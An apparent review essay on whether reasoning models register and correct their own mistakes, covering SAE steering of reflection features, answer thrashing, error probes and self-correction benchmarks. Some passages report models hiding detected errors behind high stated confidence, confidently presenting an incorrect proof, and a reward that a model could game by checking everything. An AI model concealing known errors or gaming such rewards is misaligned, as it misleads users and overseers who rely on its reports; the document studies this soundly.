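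A comparison of dictionaries gives some further support to the view that the reflection features represent more than words like "wait". Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary text. They then trained it further in stages, switching to reasoning texts, to the reasoning model, or to both. None of the 46 features was present at the start, and only 4% appeared when the base model read reasoning texts. With both the reasoning model and the reasoning texts, 51% to 60% appeared. If the features represented only words like "wait", we'd expect more of them to appear when the base model read texts full of those words.

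However, a feature counted as present only if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the new dictionary. Ward and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.74 between the backtracking directions of the same two models. A direction that exists in both models could therefore narrowly miss the threshold.

The best reply may be that a feature can be useful for steering without representing reflection. When a reasoning model writes "Wait", it usually re-examines something next. A feature that only makes this word more likely could therefore prompt useful checks, even though it would fail every test that Ma and colleagues ran. But on this view, the number of corrected answers matters more than the number of checks.

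### Rescuing answers that are already wrong

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose features by their effects on the output. Their method, SAE-Steering, covers five reasoning strategies, including backtracking and checking a result another way. They listed typical words for each strategy, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking, and used the logit lens to find features that promote at least two of these words. They then steered with each candidate and kept the features that most reliably produced the strategy.

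Fang and colleagues' shortlist worked better than choosing features by activity. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61% of their shortlisted features could produce a strategy when amplified, compared with 33% of an equally long list chosen by ReasonScore. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. A feature counted as working if language models judged the strategy more evident in the steered continuation than in an unsteered one. The figures therefore measure whether steering led to more checking or planning, not whether that helped.

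Fang and colleagues argue that the features do more than make certain words more likely. On AIME problems, raising the probability of words typical of a strategy produced that strategy in 41% of cases, while steering with the features produced it in 76%. In one example, boosting "another" only made the model write that it would check "m=another value", while steering made it consider a different approach. But they steered in the last layer, where almost no computation remains before the output, so the feature probably still worked by changing word probabilities, only for a better mixture of words. Once the model has written "maybe I can think of another approach", that text can lead it to try one.

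They then tested whether steering can correct failed answers. Each model attempted every problem eight times, and the researchers kept only the wrong attempts. At the end of the failed reasoning, they inserted "wait" and steered the model as it continued. A separate small network, the router, chose which of 15 features to steer with in each case.

The table gives the share of wrong answers that each method corrected. Self-reflection prompts the model to reconsider and answer again. Forced thinking inserts "wait" without steering. The plain steering vectors come from differences between the model's average activations during different kinds of reasoning.

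| Model and benchmark | Self-reflection | Forced thinking | Plain vectors | SAE-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 14% | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GPQA | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 10% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 4% | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 7% | 5% | 8% | 12% |

SAE-Steering did best in every row and beat forced thinking by an average of 7 points. This is the best evidence so far that steering with dictionary features can fix errors as well as add checks. Some of the differences are small, such as the 3-point margin over plain vectors for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where each figure has an uncertainty of about 7 points.

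It's less clear that reflection features caused the gain. The router could choose among five strategies, including rereading the problem and planning the next step, and the published rates aren't broken down by strategy. The router also learned from nearly 5,000 other problems which feature tended to lead to a right answer, while forced thinking and self-reflection used no such data. Testing a router that chose among five written instructions instead of features would show how much of the gain comes from picking a suitable strategy.

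The GPQA rates are low for a multiple-choice test. A model that replaced its wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would be right a third of the time. The best rate was 12%, so the models must usually have kept their answer or switched to another wrong one. A method could raise this rate just by making the model change its answer more often.

The 7-point gain that Fang and colleagues describe as an improvement in accuracy applies only to answers that were already wrong. R1-Llama-8B got 495 of its 4,000 attempts at MATH-500 wrong. Correcting 33% of those instead of 21% fixes about 59 more, or 1.5% of all attempts.

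The experiment included only wrong answers, so we don't know how many right answers the method would make wrong. Applied to every attempt by R1-Llama-8B, it would repair about 163 wrong answers, but making 4.7% of the 3,505 right answers wrong would cancel that gain. Qwen3-8B made only 141 mistakes, so making 0.9% of its right answers wrong would cancel the repairs. By comparison, Tahimic and Cheng's steering of Gemma 2 2B broke 14.66% of the programs that had been right. Until someone measures this damage, SAE-Steering is a method for repairing answers that another check has already found to be wrong.

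Fang and colleagues also tried subtracting a feature for checking work with a different method while R1-Llama-8B worked on AIME 2024 problems. Such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response, and the average response length fell from 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference equivalent to one problem.

### Turning reflection up and down

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, present RISE, a method that learns directions for reasoning behaviours without labels. They split solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into steps and trained a small dictionary of 2,048 features on the model's activations at the line break that ends each step. After training, GPT-5 classified each step as reflection, backtracking or something else. The researchers found the features most active on reflection steps, discarded those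 also active on other kinds of step, and averaged the remaining decoder directions into one reflection vector $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1.

To suppress reflection, they removed this direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the end of each step:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{w}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

Adding the second term instead of subtracting it amplifies reflection. If the activation's component along $\mathbf{w}$ is 4, subtracting the term reduces the component to 0, and adding the term increases it to 8.

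Steering has a large effect on how much the model checks its work. On AIME 2025, the model averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering. At 1.5 times the basic strength, suppression lowered this to 58.6 and amplification raised it to 166.9. The same vector, learned from mathematics, also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions.

But more checking didn't necessarily mean more corrections. In their example, the model converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It checked itself twice with suppression, four times without steering and six times with amplification, and gave the correct answer, (3, π/2), each time. Galichin and colleagues illustrate their steering with the same problem. Their model wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning with steering and 1,500 without, and gave the same answer. There was no error to fix in either case, so the example can show only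 how much reasoning the extra checking adds.

The intervention may control checking so well because of where it is applied. Zhang and colleagues steered in the final layer and only at the line breaks between steps, where the vector can do little except change the first word of the next step. If that word is "Wait" rather than a number, the model will probably begin a check, whether or not the previous step was wrong. In the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, the direction for detected errors worked mostly through later layers. A useful comparison for RISE would be to raise and lower the probability of "Wait" at the same line breaks.

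Another of their experiments suggests that much of the model's checking is unnecessary. The researchers searched for features that make the model's next-token predictions more certain, and used them to steer it. On AIME 2025, reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a drop from seven problems solved to six. The test has only 30 problems, which is too few to rule out a moderate loss in accuracy.

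The researchers also combined three confidence vectors, using weights fitted to each question. This raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points while reducing token use by 13.69%. Like the result for feature 61104, this suggests that steering can help without making the model reason for longer.

### Steering the full-size R1

All these models are small. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two dictionaries on the original DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and found features for backtracking, among others. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports early steering experiments but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether amplifying such features fixes errors. It also identifies two practical problems with testing this.

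Steering R1 from the start of its reasoning failed, and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt.

Steering strength is also harder to set in R1 than in other models. Usually, amplifying a feature makes the output increasingly about that feature until it becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its normal behaviour before becoming incoherent. One of these, a feature for answering quickly, shortened the reasoning only within a limited range of strengths. Goodfire hypothesises that the model detects that its activations are in a confused state and corrects for it, but Goodfire hasn't tested this systematically. A feature that has no effect at one strength may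 still work at a lower one. A fair test of reflection features in R1 would therefore need to try several strengths and choose among them using problems excluded from the final score.

### Whether a dictionary is needed

Starting a model's answer with a chosen word is much simpler than training a dictionary, and it can work as well. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared three ways of getting two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to reason step by step: steering with a single SAE feature, steering with a difference-in-means direction, and putting one word at the start of the answer. Constant steering produced output like "Since Since Since", so Xie started with strong steering and faded it out over the first eight or nine tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, counting an answer as right if the correct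 number appeared anywhere in it.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Difference-in-means direction | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| One SAE feature | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One added word ("Since" or "to") | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

In both models, steering the SAE feature scored within a point of adding the word, and giving worked examples scored much higher than either. Since the steering lasted only a few tokens, it probably worked as the added word did, by starting the answer in a way that leads the model to write out its steps. These features concern reasoning in general rather than reflection, but the same explanation could apply to reflection features, so a study of them should include an added "Wait" as a baseline.

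Xie's results also show that steering can greatly improve accuracy on one benchmark while making right answers wrong on another. The difference-in-means direction more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, it lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 56.0%, so at least 13% of the answers that had been right must have become wrong. The SAE feature raised accuracy on SVAMP to 70.8%.

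Dictionaries do better in other comparisons, at least against other methods that change the model's internals. *Steering LLMs?* used labelled forum posts to choose features for the AxBench benchmark. The best of these features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, although prompting remained better. AxBench measures whether a model can work a given topic, such as baseball, into a fluent and relevant response. It doesn't test whether answers are correct, so these results don't show that steering a reflection feature would repair reasoning. The paper describes steering as controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for testing what features mean.

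*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports improved reasoning both from steering with SAE features and from steering with directions computed directly from the residual stream. If both work, the improvement doesn't require a dictionary.

The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* argues that amplifying reasoning features while a model runs usually has no net benefit, and that steering spoils more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones. It proposes instead rewarding the model during training for activating such features, so that it can learn when to use them. This would address a basic weakness of constant steering, which pushes the model to check right and wrong steps alike. The reward would also have to depend on the final answer, because a model rewarded only for activating the features could increase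 its reward by checking everything.

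## Whether models register mistakes that they do not correct

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may have missed it, or may have detected it and carried on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example of the second case from the model's training. In "answer thrashing", the model switches back and forth between two answers, complains about one of them and keeps writing it.

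### A model that works out 24 and writes 48

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it writes 48. It checks, gets 24, then gives 48 as its final answer and writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." After many more attempts, some in capital letters, it writes that it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. In the answer meant for the user, the model derives S = 24 in one line and gives the area as 48 in the next.

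A wrong label probably caused the thrashing. During reinforcement learning, the training system had rewarded the model more for answering 48, although the right answer is 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with faulty labels. An attribution graph for the "48" answer led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. For one token of the problem, its output described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

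The model therefore seems to have had both a memorised answer and a calculated one. Small models that check sums by comparing digits fail for a different reason, because the correct sum appears only in layers too high to help. Here the model had already written 24, so every layer could use it, but the model still gave the memorised answer.

The "say 48" feature helps produce the mistake, but it isn't an error feature, since we'd expect it to be just as active on a problem whose answer really is 48. A good test of the explanation would be to ablate the feature while the model writes its final answer, which should then change to 24.

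### Features for slips, panic and frustration

Anthropic also found SAE features that were active during thrashing. One represents self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, and was active on many of the transcripts. Another represents frustration and was active on some of them. It was also active when the model was stuck on an integral that kept reducing to I = I, where it had no wrong answer to correct.

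A third feature represents panic and anxiety. The researchers estimate that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, excluding cases where its activity seemed spurious. These episodes included many long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. The feature may be detecting trouble that the model doesn't mention, or responding to something common in long reasoning, such as repeated failed attempts.

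The feature for admitting slips is the closest of the three to an error feature, but the transcripts are full of admitted slips, so it could be responding to the words "by accident" rather than to the 48. The useful comparison would be between its activity at the first wrong 48, before any complaint appears in the transcript, and its activity at a correct 48 elsewhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, reports thrashing in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but it sometimes stopped and returned an empty answer. Faulty labels can't explain every case, because the model also thrashed on variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, an unofficial summary of the card, describes one example in which the model kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of the intended "UseDefaultIfEmpty".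 Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing.

These figures imply that about 0.03% of Opus 4.6's episodes contained thrashing, while its panic feature was active in roughly 15 times as many. Both estimates are rough, but even if the feature was active in every episode with thrashing, about 14 in 15 of the episodes where it was active would have contained none.

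For Mythos Preview, the researchers tracked emotion vectors, which are directions that each represent one emotion concept, and averaged their activity over 40 examples of thrashing. The vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "calm" and "content" did the reverse. Because the change begins at the mistake, it is better evidence that the model registers the mistake than activity somewhere in the transcript would be. But the researchers averaged only over cases in which the model went on to protest. Tracking the same vectors on wrong answers that the model accepted without complaint would show whether the change also happens when nothing in the text reveals it.

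Another example in the card suggests that a model may not register a mistake it leaves uncorrected. The model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved, and the "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. The vectors seem to track how well the work appears to be going rather than whether it is correct.

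### Three meanings of "registers"

Suppose a model has written "15 + 7 = 23" and continued. There are three senses in which it might have registered the mistake:

- **Decodable.** A researcher can train a classifier that tells from the activations that the line is wrong. The classifier is an outsider, and the model may make no use of what it reads.
- **Used.** Some internal signal of the mistake affects what the model does next. Showing this requires an intervention that changes the signal and alters the model's behaviour.
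- **Reportable.** Asked about the line, the model calls it wrong, or gives it a lower confidence than it gives to correct lines.

A probe can decode a signal that later layers don't use. A model may also use an error signal without correcting the mistake, if something else in the model has a stronger influence on the output. In the R1 experiment, the direction for detected errors had its highest value at a mistake that the model never corrected. The mistake was therefore decodable, and clamping the direction showed that the model uses this direction in other texts.

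In answer thrashing, the model repeatedly reports its mistake and tries to correct it, but can't reliably produce the right token. This is the reverse of the usual worry that a model has knowledge it doesn't report. In an interview before the model's release, one instance of Opus 4.6 described thrashing as its computation being overridden by something external. This description agrees with the attribution graph, but it isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed.

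### What an outsider can read

There is plenty of evidence that a model's mistakes can be decoded from its internal activity. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) present Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters that uses a language model's last-layer activations and attention patterns over a whole answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, after a program had marked the answers against the known solutions. Across four models, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics and 0.83 to 0.89 on new trivia questions.

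Gnosis is a separate network, and the language model never receives its score, so the result supports only the first sense, although Ghasemabadi and Niu call it self-awareness. Much of the information is also available in the text. For the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, a reward model that read only the written answer scored 0.90 in mathematics, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis. For gpt-oss-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 from the text, while Gnosis scored 0.85 from the model's internals.

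Gnosis reached nearly its full accuracy with only the first 40% of an answer, and a version trained on the 1.7B model worked almost as well on a 4B model from the same family (0.93 against 0.96). We would also expect both results if Gnosis mostly measured how difficult a problem is. The mathematics test mixes AMC 12 problems with harder ones from the AIME, and a reader can usually tell which is which long before the answer is finished.

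*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* includes a test that controls for difficulty. Its main result is a contrast between a probe's readings and the models' stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The paper concludes that models detect their mistakes and conceal them.

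The researchers then had the model write 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to choose the one least likely to be wrong. Since all 12 solutions were to the same problem, the probe could not use difficulty to tell them apart. Its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choices and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 70% and random choice 72%. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about 90% of the problems. The researchers list this as a failure to use the signal for repairs, but the probe has probably learned which problems are hard, since it is excellent across problems and nearly useless for choosing among solutions to the same one.

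Wrong solutions still scored higher than right solutions to the same problem, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three of four models and by 0.13 in the fourth. If the scores follow a bell curve, the three larger differences correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69. Each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems.

### How much is hidden from the output

Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every alternative, and these probabilities can reveal doubt that isn't visible in the chosen word. Suppose a model is asked whether its answers are right, and it gives "no" a probability of 40% for the wrong answers and 10% for the right ones. It will answer "yes" every time, but flagging the cases where "no" has a probability above 25% will catch every mistake.

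*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that a misplaced threshold accounts for most of what other researchers have called hidden knowledge. In its tests, most of the probes' advantage was already present in the gap between the model's scores for the two verdicts. Moving the threshold corrects the problem without access to the activations. Beyond any such correction, the probes improved AUROC by 0.008 to 0.076.

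Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They built a strong detector from all the information in the output, then added the model's activations. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Activations appear to add more in many studies because the researchers compared their detectors with weaker baselines, such as a single probability.

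A model's activations sometimes clearly contain information that its answer does not reflect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe on the last layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The paper describes the information as present but not used. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses such disagreements between probe and model to detect when a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. Comparing the probe's answer with the model's worked better than using the probe's confidence alone, which was no better than the model's own confidence.

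In both cases the probe recovers the right answer, but this does not show that the model registers its own answer as wrong. To do that, the model would also have to compare the two answers. As with the probes on Gemma 2 2B's sums, the probe may be combining partial information that the model itself never combines.

### What models say about their own steps

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested the third sense directly. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they had to state, as percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that the whole solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first wrong step in each solution. To exclude problems that were too hard, Theron used only those that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 2,017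 solutions with a mistake.

The models can barely report their mistakes while they are working. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence that the solution was on track fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B, and at no more than 1.6% in the other models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561.

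In the second half of the experiment, Theron cut solutions off just after the first mistake, set both stated confidence figures to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps in solutions without mistakes. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The last column shows the share of flagged steps that would have to be wrong for inserting doubt to do more good than harm.

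| Model | After a mistake: 95% → 10% | After a correct step: 95% → 10% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The inserted doubt does not identify the mistake, but it still led to repairs in all four models. When the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the on-track figure was below 50%, the success rate after a mistake rose to between 32% and 39% in every model except Mistral. Theron concludes that self-correction is limited more by models' ability to detect mistakes than by their ability to repair them.

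With the instruction to re-examine, the models did not go back much more often after mistakes than after correct steps. Llama went back in 92.3% of continuations after a mistake and 91.7% after a correct step. For Phi-4 both figures were 83.5%, and for Qwen they were 46.7% and 42.0%. If the models had noticed the mistakes all along and only needed permission to say so, doubt should have produced a much larger difference. The low number seems to work as an instruction to check. The instruction to re-examine may hide some difference, since a model that follows it will go back in either case, but there is little sign that the models had already registered the mistakes.

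Theron measured only what the models wrote, so their activations might still have separated right steps from wrong ones. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compared activations with written output in a different task, using a probe for corrupted values in the reasoning. It describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no filter for plausible-looking output, which would explain why that confidence hardly changes when a wrong step looks like a right one.

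None of Theron's four models is a reasoning model, and all are far weaker than current models. Stronger models can be overconfident too. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### A signal that the model itself uses

The best evidence for the second sense comes from Google DeepMind. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model then answered the question again. It always chose its most probable token, so a better second answer couldn't come from random sampling.

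The model answered 75.5% of questions correctly on the first attempt and 79.2% on the second. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it called an answer wrong, it was correct about five times in six, so it could report some of its mistakes reliably enough to be useful. Perhaps the result differed from that of the step-by-step experiment because the model was judging a finished answer and had no other task.

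Kumaran and colleagues then tested what predicts which wrong answers the model will catch. The probability it had assigned to the answer's tokens did no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence reached 0.74, and a linear probe on the activations at the line break immediately after the answer reached 0.96. Later text can't affect those activations, so the signal existed before the model had read the request to check.

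The activations therefore add a good deal of information beyond stated confidence, but they predict the model's own verdict rather than the truth. A probe that separates the mistakes the model will flag from those it will approve must give most of the approved ones a low score. The experiment shows that the activations mark early the mistakes the model later catches, but it isn't evidence that they also mark the 68% it misses.

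The probe was slightly better than measures taken from the model's output at predicting which corrections would succeed. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not the model had called the first answer wrong. Stated confidence and the other output measures, combined, could not predict which replacements would be right (AUROC 0.475). The probe's AUROC was 0.614 on these 856 answers and 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

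To find out whether the model uses the signal, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the answer had been. The model's ability to detect mistakes, measured on a scale where zero is guessing, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations only at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring them at other positions a few tokens later recovered nothing, although probes could decode the signal there too, which shows that a decodable signal is not necessarily one the model uses.

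Ablating the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Ablating both did more damage in the middle layers than ablating the answer token alone. The rescue has another possible explanation, because the restored activations may contain the answer as well as an assessment of it, in which case later layers could have made the assessment themselves. Kumaran and colleagues chose the line break because it should carry less of the answer than the answer's own tokens do, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

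### Whether unspoken doubt can do anything

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that a model's uncertainty can't influence its later reasoning until the model writes it down. They reason that each new token depends only on the tokens before it, so an internal assessment that never becomes text is lost.

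A model's unspoken assessment can affect later tokens, because attention gives them access to the activations of earlier ones. The line-break experiment appears to show an unspoken signal changing a later verdict. Writing the assessment down plausibly still makes a difference, because a written "I'm not sure", like a written-out sum, can reach layers earlier than the one where an unspoken assessment forms.

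Kim and colleagues tested whether adding an expression of doubt helps two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, correct their failed solutions. They cut each solution off, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. This corrected around 15% of the failed attempts. When the cut came near the end, continuing without the phrase corrected almost none, so the gain didn't come just from trying again.

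Kim and colleagues also examined doubts that four reasoning models expressed spontaneously, when the text contained no visible error. On average, only 24% of the corrections that followed were to solutions that were wrong. Whether that is better than chance depends on how many of the solutions were wrong before correction. Either way, a spontaneous "Wait, is that right?" is weak evidence that the model has registered a mistake. They argue that unreliable doubts are still useful, because some errors never produce a contradiction for the model to react to.

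### The same mistake in the prompt and in the model's own answer

If a model corrects a mistake when a user makes it, the model has the knowledge to recognise it. *Self-Correction Bench* uses this to separate ignorance from inaction. In its simplest items, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, and the text says 3. In one version the 3 is in the user's message, and in the other it is in the model's own reply, which the model can then continue. The blind spot is

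$$1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{mistake in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{mistake in the user's message})}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake and 20% of the time when the mistake is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%.

The large blind spots in *Self-Correction Bench* rule out missing knowledge as the explanation for most of these failures. They don't show that the model registered the 3 in its own reply and ignored it, because it may never have checked. Adding "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, but the model could have done all of the checking after that word.

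The study also examined activations in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researcher averaged the activations at the last token of each mistake, once with the mistake in the user's turn and once with it in the model's, and subtracted the user average from the model average. Steering along this difference-in-means direction made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Both versions contain the same mistake, so the subtraction cancels anything that represents it equally in each. The direction can therefore represent whose turn it is, or the text's position in the conversation, but it isn't an error signal. To find one, the researcher would need to compare activations for a wrong and a right reply in the model's own turn, and check whether they differ as much as in the user's turn.

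These mistakes were all planted, but the study also took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. So models can recognise some natural mistakes that they don't act on, but these seem to be a small minority. The models may lack the knowledge to recognise the rest, since whatever misled a model while writing can mislead it again while reading. The example of Opus 4.6, which could calculate 24 but did not write it, is striking partly because such cases are rare.

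### Near-perfect signals that could not be turned into corrections

Even a clear internal signal may be hard to use, as Basu, Patel and colleagues found when they studied missed emergencies in patient messages. Physicians had judged that 144 of the 400 messages described an emergency or another hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of them (45%), while linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

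That number subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which are different quantities, and each has its own problem. The 45% detection rate came from a program that searched the model's replies for particular phrases and missed advice in the third person, such as a suggestion to contact the patient's doctor. With a better program, the rate rose to 73%.

The AUROC of 0.982 may overstate how well the probes detect hazards. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that knew only which of these two sources a message came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probes already reached 0.954 in layer 3, where differences in writing style are easier to detect than medical danger. Testing the probes separately on messages from each source would show how much of their signal concerns hazards.

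The probe also detects a property of the patient's message, which the model could represent without registering that its own reply was wrong. A second direction, the difference in average activations between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, comes closer to measuring whether the model registers its mistake. It separated caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814.

Attempts to turn these signals into corrections mostly failed. In Basu and colleagues' SAE, 3,695 of the 16,384 features were statistically associated with hazards, but clamping the top 20 changed none of the model's verdicts, even at twice their average level on detected hazards. They suggest that later layers compensated. But clamping random features had no effect either, and the dictionary was poor, so the test can't show whether the features don't affect the verdicts or the intervention was too weak to change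 them.

Steering with the difference-in-means direction worked somewhat better, but only when the steering was strong. At the standard strength, it corrected 5 misses and disrupted 5 detections, while a random direction corrected 7 and disrupted 7. At five times that strength, the learned direction corrected 10 more cases than it disrupted, while a random one disrupted 6 more than it corrected. This suggests that the learned direction carries something the model uses. Even at its best setting, it left most of the misses uncorrected.

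Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as an alarm instead, with a person reviewing the cases it flags. That would need only the first sense of registering a mistake and a threshold set for a realistic mix of messages. Just 12 of the 200 messages from real patients described a hazard.
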